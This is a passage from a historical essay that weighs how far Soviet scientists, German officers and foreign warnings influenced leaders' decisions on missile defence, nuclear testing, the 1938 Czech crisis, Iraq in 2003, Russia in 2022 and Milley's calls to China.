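The Soviet case fits the comparison less neatly. Access to the state was certainly hard to get, as Millionshchikov's wait for permission shows. But nobody knows when the top leaders were persuaded, so it is unclear whether the state then moved quickly. If they were persuaded in 1964, when Millionshchikov was coming round, the government took four years to offer talks. If they were persuaded in the second half of 1967, it took less than a year, but then the Glassboro summit is as likely a cause as anything the scientists said.

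The theory also implies that an outsider who persuades the wrong people in a centralised state achieves very little. Hundreds of Soviet physicists could have agreed with Doty without affecting policy if Keldysh had not been one of them.

### Other explanations for the Soviet change

Perhaps the Soviet leaders just didn't want to pay. Foster's minimum of $15–20 billion was an American estimate, and the burden on the smaller Soviet economy would have been heavier. A treaty was also better than quietly building less, because it stopped the Americans too. But the same leaders were spending enormous sums on long-range missiles, so they were willing to pay for weapons they believed in.

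The Kremlin may have stopped believing in the Moscow system. According to Unredacted, Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote in May 1966 that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm it. It later emerged that the system could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles. If the Kremlin knew this, it gave up almost nothing by accepting limits on missile defence in 1972.

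The Kremlin may not have known of the failure, since officials rarely pass on bad news about their own projects. The scientists argued in part that defences would not work, so the leadership may have learned of the failure partly through the meetings. In that case, the explanations based on technical disappointment and foreign persuasion partly overlap.

American bargaining could also account for a lot. By 1969 the United States was preparing to build a more advanced system, and a leader could want to stop a rival's better weapon without having any theory of crisis stability. The Americans had their own reason to trade. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, says that Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat. Kissinger told members of Congress in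 June 1972 that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to keep building offensive weapons. He had heard Doty say much the same in Moscow in 1967.

Bargaining explains why the Soviets wanted a treaty in 1970 better than it explains why they changed their minds in 1967 or 1968, before there was anything to bargain over. The bargaining explanation also weakens the claim that they had accepted the scientists' reasoning, because Soviet diplomats had good reason to speak of stability to Americans who cared about it, whatever they believed themselves.

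The Soviet military was also changing its views. The historian David Holloway describes a shift during the 1960s from striking first to making sure enough missiles would survive to strike back. A military that relies on striking back has reason to fear American defences. Much of the pressure for this shift came from the armed forces, although Keldysh spoke for the new view at an important meeting on offensive weapons. The scientists may have contributed, but the shift was too broad for them to have caused it.

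### How much difference the scientists made

Two accounts are about equally likely given the evidence. In the first, every technical adviser had given up on missile defence by the time the talks began, and the leaders would have accepted limits even if they did not care about stability, because they wanted an agreement with Washington and would lose nothing by this one. In the second, some people in Moscow still believed in the technology, and the leaders needed a reason to stop them.

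The scientists could have been decisive only on the second account, and even then American officials were making the same argument, at Foster's lunch in 1964, at Glassboro and throughout the official talks. The two governments also had private channels, and according to the State Department, Johnson and Khrushchev exchanged confidential messages during 1964. If the second account has an even chance of being right, and the officials would have succeeded by themselves half the time, the probability that the scientists made the difference is about one in four (0.5 × 0.5). The estimate for the officials is only a guess. If they could never have persuaded the Soviet leaders by themselves, the probability would be one in two.

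Trust is the best reason to rate Pugwash's influence higher. Kosygin had good reason to suspect McNamara of trying to talk him out of a useful weapon. Artsimovich had known the Americans for years and could judge whether they were sincere. He could also raise objections, think them over at home and raise them again at the next meeting, which no reader of an American journal could do. Some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash reached the same view by reading and thinking for themselves, but Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent. Kubbig (1998), who studied the conferences from previously neglected sources, describes the scientists as icebreakers during the Cold War and the Vietnam war, but also finds limits to what they achieved.

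A one-in-four chance of causing such a treaty would be a remarkable return on the cost of travel and a Ford Foundation grant. It would be a mistake to expect the same odds from the next dialogue, because people study Pugwash and missile defence as the famous success and hear much less about unofficial talks that changed nothing. The treaty also did less than its admirers hoped. Neither country was about to build a large defence in 1972, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing rapidly afterwards. The treaty's main benefit was probably that the two governments found they could reach an agreement at all.

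### Persuading the leadership

A government that wants to split a leader from his insiders can take some encouragement from this, but only about getting insiders to warn him. Soviet scientists heard a foreign argument about a dangerous technology, some of them believed it, and some probably repeated it to powerful people. Giving advice is the safest thing an insider can do. As far as anyone knows, none of the scientists delayed the Moscow system, refused to work on it or threatened anybody. Insiders did remove Khrushchev in October 1964, the year Millionshchikov was changing his mind, but the organisers came from the party apparatus and the KGB, not from among the scientists.

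The scientists also did not have to overcome a leader who wanted to gamble. Brezhnev and Kosygin could keep their offices without missile defence, and an arms agreement with the United States would be an achievement to show their colleagues. Doty's argument made missile defences look more dangerous to both the scientists and the leaders, and nobody had much to lose by accepting it. A leader who expected to fall from power without a working missile defence could have understood the argument and built one anyway.

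Such a leader would also have found Pugwash easy to deal with. In late 1966, when the Vietnam war had made meetings with Americans unwelcome, the authorities delayed Millionshchikov for a year by withholding permission. They did not need to arrest him or purge the Academy.

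## Soviet scientists who warned their own leaders, 1954–1987

The Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash brought home an argument they had heard from Americans. Ten years earlier, the scientific heads of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme had reached a more alarming conclusion on their own and reported it to the leadership in writing.

### The physicists' paper and Malenkov's speech, 1954

In March 1954 four senior scientists in the Soviet nuclear programme drafted an article warning that nuclear war could end life on Earth. Igor Kurchatov had directed the programme's research since 1943. Abram Alikhanov had led the building of its first heavy-water reactor, Isaak Kikoin was in charge of separating uranium, and A. P. Vinogradov oversaw the science at the plant that turned plutonium into metal for bombs. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the draft in a 1994 article for the Cold War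 International History Project.

The scientists reasoned that designers could make a hydrogen bomb almost as powerful as they liked, and that nobody could really defend against one. A single bomb would flatten every house within 10 to 15 kilometres. Wind would then carry radioactive dust around the world, and rain and snow would bring it down. They wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would make life impossible everywhere on Earth, and they called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

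The estimate of a hundred bombs was probably much too low. By 1980 the nuclear powers had exploded more than 400 megatons in the atmosphere, equal to about thirty bombs the size of the American test of 1 March 1954. The fallout did lasting harm but came nowhere near ending life.

The scientists put the warning inside an attack on President Eisenhower, who had proposed an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful uses. They objected that nuclear power stations would also produce plutonium for bombs. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for the programme, had helped with the draft. On 1 April he sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, with copies to Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. The programme was secret, so the scientists whose judgment counted most could not sign the draft. Malyshev suggested publishing it under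 the names of other scientists, who were well known abroad and had no connection with weapons.

Malenkov had already given a similar warning in public on 12 March, when he said that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". Soviet leaders had always taught that such a war would destroy only capitalism, and TIME's *Facing the Facts* reported that his statement was news to Russians.

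Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov what was in the paper before he spoke, but this is a guess. The scientists finished the draft after the speech, since it mentions a second American explosion, which took place on 27 March. Malenkov could also have drawn his conclusion from the news. The day before he spoke, it became public that the American test of 1 March had forced an unplanned evacuation. Reading about an earlier American test had been enough to alarm Winston Churchill. In a letter to Eisenhower on 9 March, which Holloway quotes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, he worried that four or five such bombs would obliterate several million Londoners.

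Malenkov, Khrushchev and Molotov were then competing to succeed Stalin, who had died a year earlier. Someone, presumably Khrushchev, Molotov or both, vetoed publication of the scientists' article. Both men attacked Malenkov at a Central Committee meeting in April, and he retreated within weeks, saying that the Soviet Union would crush any nuclear attack with its own nuclear weapons and that capitalism would collapse.

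Although Malenkov had retreated from his March statement, Khrushchev called it "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful" at another Central Committee meeting in January 1955 and complained that it spread hopelessness. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die in a war. "It would be better to supply everyone with coffins now," he said. He had a serious point, since a government that publicly expects to perish in any nuclear war gives its enemies a reason to doubt its threats. Malenkov lost the premiership in February. The speech was one of several charges against him, along with his former closeness to Stalin's police chief, Lavrenty Beria.

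Khrushchev then adopted the view he had condemned. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, his defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, told Eisenhower that he personally favoured abolishing atomic and hydrogen weapons. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok leave open whether Khrushchev had ever believed his criticism of Malenkov, but he changed his position so quickly that the criticism looks mostly tactical.

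The scientists came to no harm, and Kurchatov led the programme until his death in 1960. The head of the government, who had said the same thing in public, lost his office because his colleagues objected to his caution. A foreign government would hope for the reverse, with cautious colleagues turning against a leader who takes risks.

Smirnov and Zubok give Kurchatov much of the credit for teaching Soviet leaders what nuclear war would mean. Smirnov may have been biased, since he worked at the institute named after Kurchatov, and the leaders also learned about it in other ways. In September 1954, for example, Zhukov supervised an exercise in which an aircraft dropped a 20-kiloton bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle on the site.

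The knowledge did not make Khrushchev careful, whoever taught him. He recalled coming home from Geneva encouraged because he realised that his enemies probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them. A leader who knows that the other side dreads war may conclude that threats will work. In November 1956 the Soviet government reminded Britain and France that its rockets could reach them, and Khrushchev later took much greater risks over Berlin and Cuba.

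### Sakharov's objection to nuclear tests, 1961

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, to write against the "clean" bomb that the United States said it was developing. Sakharov calculated how many people would die from testing such a bomb. Even a "clean" bomb creates radioactive carbon when it explodes in the air, and the carbon adds a tiny dose of radiation to everyone alive for thousands of years. If no dose is completely safe, a tiny risk to billions of people adds up to many deaths. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he estimated 6,600 deaths per megaton over 8,000 years from the carbon alone. His memoirs, which Sakharov.space quotes, give 10,000 per megaton. Most of his Soviet colleagues thought tests practically harmless, as did Edward Teller in the United States.

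Khrushchev welcomed the argument. In March 1958 he had announced a halt to Soviet tests, and that June he personally approved an article by Sakharov for foreign readers. The United States and Britain were still testing, so Sakharov's figures embarrassed them.

In July 1961 Khrushchev summoned the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume. Only Sakharov openly objected. He argued that new tests would teach the designers little and would damage international security. In his memoirs he recalled passing Khrushchev a note during the meeting, which Khrushchev pocketed. At the dinner afterwards Khrushchev answered it in front of everybody. He said that Sakharov should make bombs and leave politics to people who understood it, and that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to men like Sakharov.

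Sakharov went back to work on the tests. On 30 October a Soviet aircraft dropped a 50-megaton bomb, built under his direction, over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The blast remains the largest humans have caused. By Sakharov's own estimate of deaths from radioactive carbon, it would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

Few people were as valuable to the Soviet state as Sakharov, but he could not delay a single test. One reason is that he argued in his note that the tests were technically pointless, which mattered little to Khrushchev, who was in the middle of a confrontation over Berlin and wanted to frighten the West. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev defends the new tests to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as a response to Western threats. Viktor Adamsky and Smirnov, in another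 article for the Cold War International History Project, write that the 50-megaton bomb never had any military significance and was a demonstration of force.

Sakharov also had nothing left to withhold. He had already given the state his best ideas, and dozens of colleagues knew how to use them. The state needed him for the next invention but could explode its existing weapons without him. A second weapons institute, opened in 1955, could also take over the work.

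A joint refusal by the designers might have hurt Khrushchev, but nobody joined Sakharov, and Sakharov did not threaten to resign. He trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes and freed many of Stalin's prisoners, and he thought a head of government might know things about foreign policy that a physicist did not.

Sakharov lost that trust in September 1962. The two institutes had built very similar bombs, and the ministry meant to test both. He could see that one test was unnecessary and that no diplomatic secret could explain it. He tried desperately to stop it and failed. "I dropped my face on the table and wept," he wrote.

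The following year the Soviet leadership accepted an American proposal to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with convincing them, which probably overstates his role. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in the meantime, and exempting underground tests avoided their dispute over inspections. But Sakharov did urge the ban, and this time Khrushchev wanted an agreement.

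The state did not punish Sakharov for his objection in 1961, and a few months later it gave him his third Hero of Socialist Labour medal. He kept his post until July 1968. His essay calling for coexistence with the West had just appeared abroad, and the authorities removed him as politically unreliable, according to Sakharov.space. After he denounced the invasion of Afghanistan, the Politburo exiled him to the closed city of Gorky.

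### The Committee of Soviet Scientists, 1983–1987

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, which critics called Star Wars. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to build something similar.

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Soviet leaders against it. He was an expert on powerful lasers and had already helped the Central Committee review a Soviet plan for orbital interceptors. Soon after Reagan's speech he set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputies were the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin.

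The Committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project had founded, and asked whether Americans who argued against missile defence in the 1960s had changed their minds. They had not. Von Hippel (2013), who chaired the Federation at the time, writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that one of those opponents, Richard Garwin, then explained the weaknesses of the American plans to his Soviet colleagues, such as that giant laser stations in orbit would be easy targets and that sensors would have trouble telling warheads from light decoys. The Committee also talked to supporters of SDI, including Teller.

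In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended an "asymmetric response": spending money on ways to defeat the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) instead of copying it. In December 1985 Velikhov presented this policy to reporters with a deputy chief of the general staff beside him. He claimed that Soviet countermeasures would be twice as cost-effective as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*.

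The Committee also studied *nuclear winter*, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet. If it was right, a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation might still starve. Von Hippel (2013) describes the Committee's calculations as one-dimensional, meaning they treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. Such a model can estimate the average drop in temperature but not how much the oceans would reduce it. American scientists were making similar calculations, and in December 1983 Kapitsa and Velikhov discussed the results at a forum in the US Senate. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that this research had been a great stimulus to him, but nobody has tied a particular decision to it.

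Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. Velikhov had travelled with him to London the previous December and became a close adviser. On 30 July Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviets had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, that America needed to test its own, and that nobody could verify a ban.

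To remove the last objection, Velikhov proposed at a conference in Copenhagen that October that private foreign scientists listen for explosions near the main Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Academy to place seismometers around the test sites of both countries. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), the NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. The first American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

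Many members of the Politburo disliked letting Americans in and getting nothing comparable in return. After Velikhov briefed them, Gorbachev wondered whether to go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" The story flatters Velikhov, but *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) also reports strong opposition in the Politburo.

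The results were easy to understand. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording, made in Norway, of a half-kiloton explosion 4,000 kilometres away in Kazakhstan that had coincided with an earthquake. The explosion stood out clearly at higher frequencies, where the distant earthquake was faint. On 8 August 1986, in the House of Representatives, Congressman Edward Markey held up the first recording from the new stations. That month the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did not test. But the administration kept testing, Gorbachev ended his moratorium in February 1987, and American tests continued until 1992.

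### What the Committee changed

Cost alone might have kept the Soviet Union from copying SDI. Around 1980, before the Committee existed, the Central Committee's reviewers rejected the orbital interceptors as too expensive and too vulnerable. Velikhov took part in that review, so the effects of scientific advice and cost are hard to separate. In Physics Today in 1989, he claimed only that scientists had influenced the leadership "to some extent".

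Gorbachev also wanted to end the arms race before anyone gave him a technical argument for doing so. Velikhov had access to him partly because they agreed. A leader who chooses like-minded advisers will seem to follow their advice. As with Pugwash, most accounts of the advice Gorbachev received come from the people who gave it or from their American friends.

Gorbachev did not always listen to his scientists. In September 1985 he called missile defence "sheer fantasy", as Velikhov and Sagdeev had told him. Yet at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he offered deep cuts in Soviet missiles, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Podvig (2013) notes that this looks like the behaviour of a country afraid of its rival's technology, and that historians long had little reliable evidence about the Soviet response to SDI. If Gorbachev had fully accepted that the system would never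 work, he would have had little reason to give up an agreement over it.

Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped making missile cuts depend on SDI, as Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest political advisers, had recommended in writing in February. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, told a forum in Moscow that space weapons would be a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940. Velikhov and Sagdeev had been saying the same thing in private, but von Hippel and colleagues think Sakharov's public argument helped because nobody could rebut it. Congress had also limited SDI to research by then, which made it less frightening. In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated 2,611 land-based missiles.

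The moratorium does not prove much about the scientists' influence either. Khrushchev had announced one in 1958, and if the Americans were right about the new warheads, a pause did the Soviet armed forces little harm. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, accepts Matthew Evangelista's case that the halt was "at least in part" the work of scientists and campaigners from several countries. That seems fair. He also describes the opposing view, that Reagan's military spending left Gorbachev no choice. That spending might explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but not why he let American environmentalists put instruments near his test site.

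Soviet scientists were probably decisive in getting the seismic stations set up. Velikhov proposed them, found foreign partners and moved before the Politburo could refuse. He still needed Gorbachev's consent, but there would have been no proposal without him.

### Why some warnings succeeded

Khrushchev's treatment of Sakharov is the best evidence that a leader's receptiveness to warnings depends on more than his character. Sakharov made much the same case against nuclear testing to him three times. Khrushchev published it in 1958, when it embarrassed the Americans, ridiculed it in 1961, when he wanted to look dangerous over Berlin, and accepted a partial test ban in 1963, when he wanted an agreement. A foreign government could therefore easily misjudge how a leader will respond to a warning if it relies on how he responded to the previous one.

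Rivals mattered most in 1954. Malenkov shared power with two men who could gain from calling him weak, and he fell within a year. By 1961 Khrushchev had defeated his rivals, but he still cared about looking tough in front of his scientists. Gorbachev was in a much better position. Grigory Romanov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry and had competed for the leadership, retired on 1 July 1985, four weeks before Gorbachev announced the moratorium. Weeks's research suggests that leaders who share power start fewer conflicts, but Malenkov's colleagues used their power to punish him for speaking of the danger.

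Evidence that outsiders could check helped only when people disagreed about facts. By the end of March 1954, Eisenhower had told the public how destructive hydrogen bombs were. This did not help Malenkov, because his rivals attacked him for talking about the danger, not for getting the physics wrong. In 1961, Khrushchev did not dispute the deaths from fallout either. But in 1986 people did disagree about whether instruments could detect a small explosion. A recording could settle that question, though most of the people it persuaded were in Washington.

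A foreign government can supply evidence, but it can do little about a leader's needs or his rivals, and a warning that visibly comes from abroad may give those rivals another accusation to make. Velikhov worked openly with Americans for years without suffering for it, but he was a friend of the party's leader and had invited the Americans himself.

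## Messages sent to a rival's officers and officials

Velikhov and his American colleagues could work together openly because the Soviet leader approved. A government without the rival leader's approval can still address the rival's officers and officials in a speech, a leaflet or a telephone call. In 1938, unusually, a rival's officers asked for such a message.

### The plot against Hitler, 1938

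On 28 May 1938 Hitler told his generals that he meant to wipe Czechoslovakia off the map, and soon gave the army until 1 October to be ready. General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's General Staff, expected Britain and France to intervene and Germany to lose. He argued this in a series of memoranda, keeping to military arguments in the hope that Hitler would listen. On 4 August the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, read one of them to the senior generals and declared that they agreed with it, although two dissented. One of the two told Hitler, who called senior officers to his mountain house and rejected Beck's reasoning. Beck resigned on 18 August but agreed to keep his resignation secret, which removed most of its effect. His successor, Franz Halder, shared his fears.

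Beck and Hitler disagreed mainly about whether Britain and France would fight. Only the British and French governments could settle that, so a British threat would help Beck more than another memorandum. Just before he resigned, he sent Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative landowner, to London. According to a chronology from the International Churchill Society, Beck told Kleist he would put an end to the regime if Kleist brought back "certain proof that England will fight" for Czechoslovakia.

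Kleist travelled on a false passport, and a relative in a general's uniform escorted him past the passport check and onto the plane. He told Sir Robert Vansittart, a senior adviser at the Foreign Office, that he had come with a rope around his neck. He said that the generals all opposed the war but could not stop it without outside help, and that after 27 September it would be too late. He also wanted a leading British politician to give a speech that would appeal to German officers and the German public. McMenamin (2014), who thinks the plot could have succeeded, reports that Kleist promised a new government within 48 hours if Britain and France stood firm.

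Vansittart objected that such a speech would unite the Germans, because a foreigner would openly be trying to divide them. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain compared Kleist to the Jacobites, the exiles who plotted at the French court to restore a deposed English king, and thought he should discount much of what Kleist said. His suspicion was reasonable, since someone who needs foreign help has good reason to exaggerate what he could do with it. On 27 August a British minister repeated Chamberlain's vague warning from March, which Kleist had already told Vansittart was not enough.

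Winston Churchill, who held no office, was more forthcoming. He gave Kleist a letter predicting that an invasion would bring "a renewal of the world war". According to McMenamin, the Gestapo found Kleist's copy in his desk after the 1944 attempt on Hitler's life, and it led to Kleist's execution.

On 7 September Theodor Kordt, a diplomat at the German embassy, entered Downing Street through the garden to see the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax. He brought a message from his brother at the foreign ministry in Berlin, which a cousin had memorized and passed on to him. Kordt asked for a public declaration by radio that would enable the army's leaders to move against Hitler. McMenamin writes that Halifax wanted to make a statement and that Chamberlain stopped him. Chamberlain already had a secret plan to fly to Germany and negotiate.

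The negotiations nearly failed when Hitler raised his demands and set a deadline of 2 p.m. on 28 September. By McMenamin's account, a raiding party of fifty men collected automatic weapons and hand grenades in Berlin early that morning. The party was to escort General Erwin von Witzleben when he arrested Hitler at the Chancellery, where no more than fifteen SS guards were on duty at a time. Some of the plotters secretly intended to shoot Hitler during the arrest. Minutes before the deadline, Hitler invited the British, French and Italian leaders to Munich, where they gave him the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The plotters no longer had a war to prevent, and a few days later they burned their plans in Witzleben's fireplace.

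### Would the generals have acted?

Hans Gisevius, one of the plotters, concluded that Chamberlain had saved Hitler. Some historians doubt it. A review of Terry Parssinen's history of the plot, posted by the 16 Beaver Group, points out that on 28 September Brauchitsch refused to authorise the coup until he had spoken to Hitler, and was on his way to do so when he heard about Munich. The reviewer adds that the plotters had not agreed on whether to kill Hitler or exactly when to strike, and that it was far from clear what would happen afterwards.

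Much of the evidence also comes from what the conspirators wrote or said after the war. Churchill believed in the plot, but he noted that once these men were prisoners of the Allies, it was in their interest to dwell on their efforts for peace.

The following year offers a rough test. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 and declared war in September. Beck could hardly have asked for stronger proof that Britain would fight, but nobody arrested Hitler. By May 1939 Chamberlain had also come to rely on the generals, writing to his sister that they would not let Hitler risk a major war. The test is imperfect because the generals' position had changed. Munich had made their warnings look foolish, Hitler's pact with Stalin had removed the danger of fighting the Soviet Union, and many German officers wanted Polish territory. Vansittart later recalled that Kleist had wanted some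 too.

A firm threat might also have made Hitler retreat, in which case there would have been no coup. Gisevius remembered this as the plotters' main worry. The threat might instead have provoked him. In May, Britain had warned Germany during a false alarm about troop movements, and the world thought Hitler had backed down. A few days later, he gave the order to destroy Czechoslovakia.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a British threat had a 40% chance of making Hitler back down. If he went ahead, suppose the generals had a 50% chance of acting and, if they acted, a 50% chance of succeeding, which is roughly the historical success rate of coups. The threat would then lead to a German retreat 40% of the time, a successful coup 15% of the time and war 45% of the time. Britain's military chiefs had advised in March that nobody could save Czechoslovakia and that Italy and Japan might join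 a war. To accept those odds, Chamberlain would have needed a lot of faith in men he had never met. Britain still went to war a year later, without the Czech army on its side.

### The warning to Iraqi officers, 2003

On 17 March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. The official text, in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2003), includes a message to Iraqi soldiers and officials. Bush asked them not to fight for a dying regime, destroy oil wells or obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction. He warned that the United States would prosecute war criminals and would not accept "I was just following orders" as a defence. He promised clear instructions on how units could avoid attack.

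American aircraft broadcast the speech to Iraq, as Garamone (2003) reported in *Bush Gives Hussein 48 Hours to Leave Iraq*. American forces also dropped millions of leaflets and e-mailed Iraqi officers. The Heritage Foundation's *President Bush's Clarion Call For War With Iraq* interpreted the threat of prosecution as an attempt to deter Saddam's subordinates from using chemical or biological weapons.

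The warning required much less of an officer than Beck's plot did. An Iraqi battery commander could comply by doing nothing, without knowing what other officers would do. He could also believe the threat, because an army large enough to carry it out was waiting in Kuwait. Any reward Saddam could offer him for obedience would be worthless if Saddam was about to fall.

Nobody can say whether the warning worked, because Iraq had no usable stock of these weapons. After the invasion, American inspectors found only old munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. No officer received an order to fire, so none could disobey one. Even if Iraq had possessed the weapons and not used them, the reason could have been that Saddam never gave the order, that his officers refused it, or that the Americans advanced too fast for anyone to carry it out. Only a refusal by the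 officers would count as a success for the warning.

Some Iraqi commanders apparently believed the weapons existed until Saddam told them otherwise a few months before the war. They may have taken the warning seriously and privately decided to disobey, but such a decision leaves no evidence.

There is some evidence on whether Bush's other requests, not to burn oil wells and not to fight, had an effect. Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti wells on fire in 1991, while only about ten burned in Iraq's southern fields in 2003. But American and British troops seized those fields at the start of the invasion, which may also explain the difference. Many Iraqi soldiers went home without fighting in 2003, but tens of thousands had surrendered in 1991, when the United States had not e-mailed their officers.

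Two months after the speech, the American occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army. Officers who had followed the leaflets' instructions to go home lost their careers along with those who had fought. Bush kept his word, since he had promised only that their units would not be attacked, but officers in other countries could see that complying had not saved the Iraqis' careers. Iraqis also remembered February 1991, when Bush's father urged the army and the people to force Saddam aside and then did not help those who rebelled. An officer could reasonably believe American threats but doubt that he would be rewarded for complying.

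### Sanctions and nuclear warnings to Russia, 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the assets of many of Russia's richest businessmen and seized their yachts. Some officials hoped the losses would turn these men against the war. The governments never clearly said what a businessman had to do to get his money back.

In April 2022 the banker Oleg Tinkov publicly condemned the war as insane, which is presumably what the sanctioning governments wanted. He said that the Kremlin then forced him to sell his share of his bank for about 3% of its value. Britain had sanctioned him in March and did not lift the sanctions until July 2023. For over a year he was worse off than a businessman who kept quiet, because he had lost his stake in the bank and was still under sanctions. Mikhail Fridman, another sanctioned billionaire, called the war a tragedy but insisted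 that he had no influence over President Vladimir Putin. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but it was probably true. These men owed their fortunes to the Kremlin's tolerance and commanded no troops, and the sanctions made it harder for them to live outside Russia.

Anatoly Chubais, Putin's climate envoy, resigned and left the country in March. Hardly any other senior official did. The others may have supported the war, or they may have feared being treated as Tinkov was.

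In the autumn, as Russia's army retreated, the United States contacted three of Putin's senior officials about the danger of escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* gives the sequence. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu on 21 October. Two days later Shoigu, on Putin's direct orders, called Austin and three other ministers to allege that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, on 24 October. On 14 November CIA director William Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara.

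According to the American broadcaster VOA, a White House spokesperson said that Burns was there to convey the consequences of using nuclear weapons and was not negotiating about anything. The newspaper Kommersant first reported the meeting, and the White House then confirmed it, according to DW's *US and Russian spy chiefs hold talks in Ankara* (2022).

As far as anyone knows, the Americans did not ask any of these men to disobey Putin. They used them as messengers, as Putin used Shoigu. A private warning is still useful, because the sender can be specific and the leader can back down without appearing to give in to a public threat. But the three were unlikely to revolt. Three days before the invasion, Putin had pressed a stammering Naryshkin on television until he gave the answer Putin wanted. American intelligence also reported that senior Russian officers had discussed when they might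 use a nuclear weapon, reportedly without Putin.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and its threats soon faded. Arndt and Horovitz (2023) describe daily threats and warnings in October 2022 and the "sudden demise" of nuclear rhetoric in November. Burns cannot have started the change, because Putin had already said in late October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine made no sense, and on 2 November his foreign ministry issued a statement on the need to prevent nuclear war. The calls to Shoigu and Gerasimov came early enough to have helped.

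The messages to Russian officials are only one possible explanation for why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in November 2022. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats on 4 November. A week later the Russian army completed its withdrawal from the city of Kherson without being trapped, which removed the emergency most likely to lead to nuclear use. Putin may also have intended the threats only to frighten the West out of arming Ukraine. Any of these could explain the outcome, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows what Shoigu, Gerasimov or Naryshkin told Putin. If the chance of nuclear use that autumn was one in ten, there was a 90% chance that even a message with no effect would appear to have worked.

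### General Milley's calls to Beijing, 2020–21

In 2020, Chinese officials worried that President Trump would act recklessly. Milley's memorandum *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders* lists the signs. In August, Chinese scholars feared that Trump would provoke a conflict to win the November election. In late September, state media speculated about an "October surprise". On 21 October, foreign media claimed that all five of China's regional commands were on high alert. The next day, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, told Milley to contact General Li Zuocheng, the head of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department.

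Milley spoke to Li by secure video link on 30 October, with eight people sitting in, and again on 8 January 2021, with eleven. The second call came two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, but the Chinese had requested it on 31 December. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), Milley described the message as "We are not going to attack you." Milley told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about the January call soon after it ended.

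The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa gave a more alarming version in their book *Peril*. They called the conversations secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China first if Trump ordered an attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). Task & Purpose (2021) reported that Milley told a House committee he was not going to tip off an enemy about an actual plan.

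If Milley's account is right, he was a loyal officer carrying out instructions. He told the senators he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack. In *Peril*'s version, he went much further than Kleist's British hosts could have hoped a serving German general would go. The number of people listening to the calls supports his claim that they were not secret, but it does not show exactly what he said to Li.

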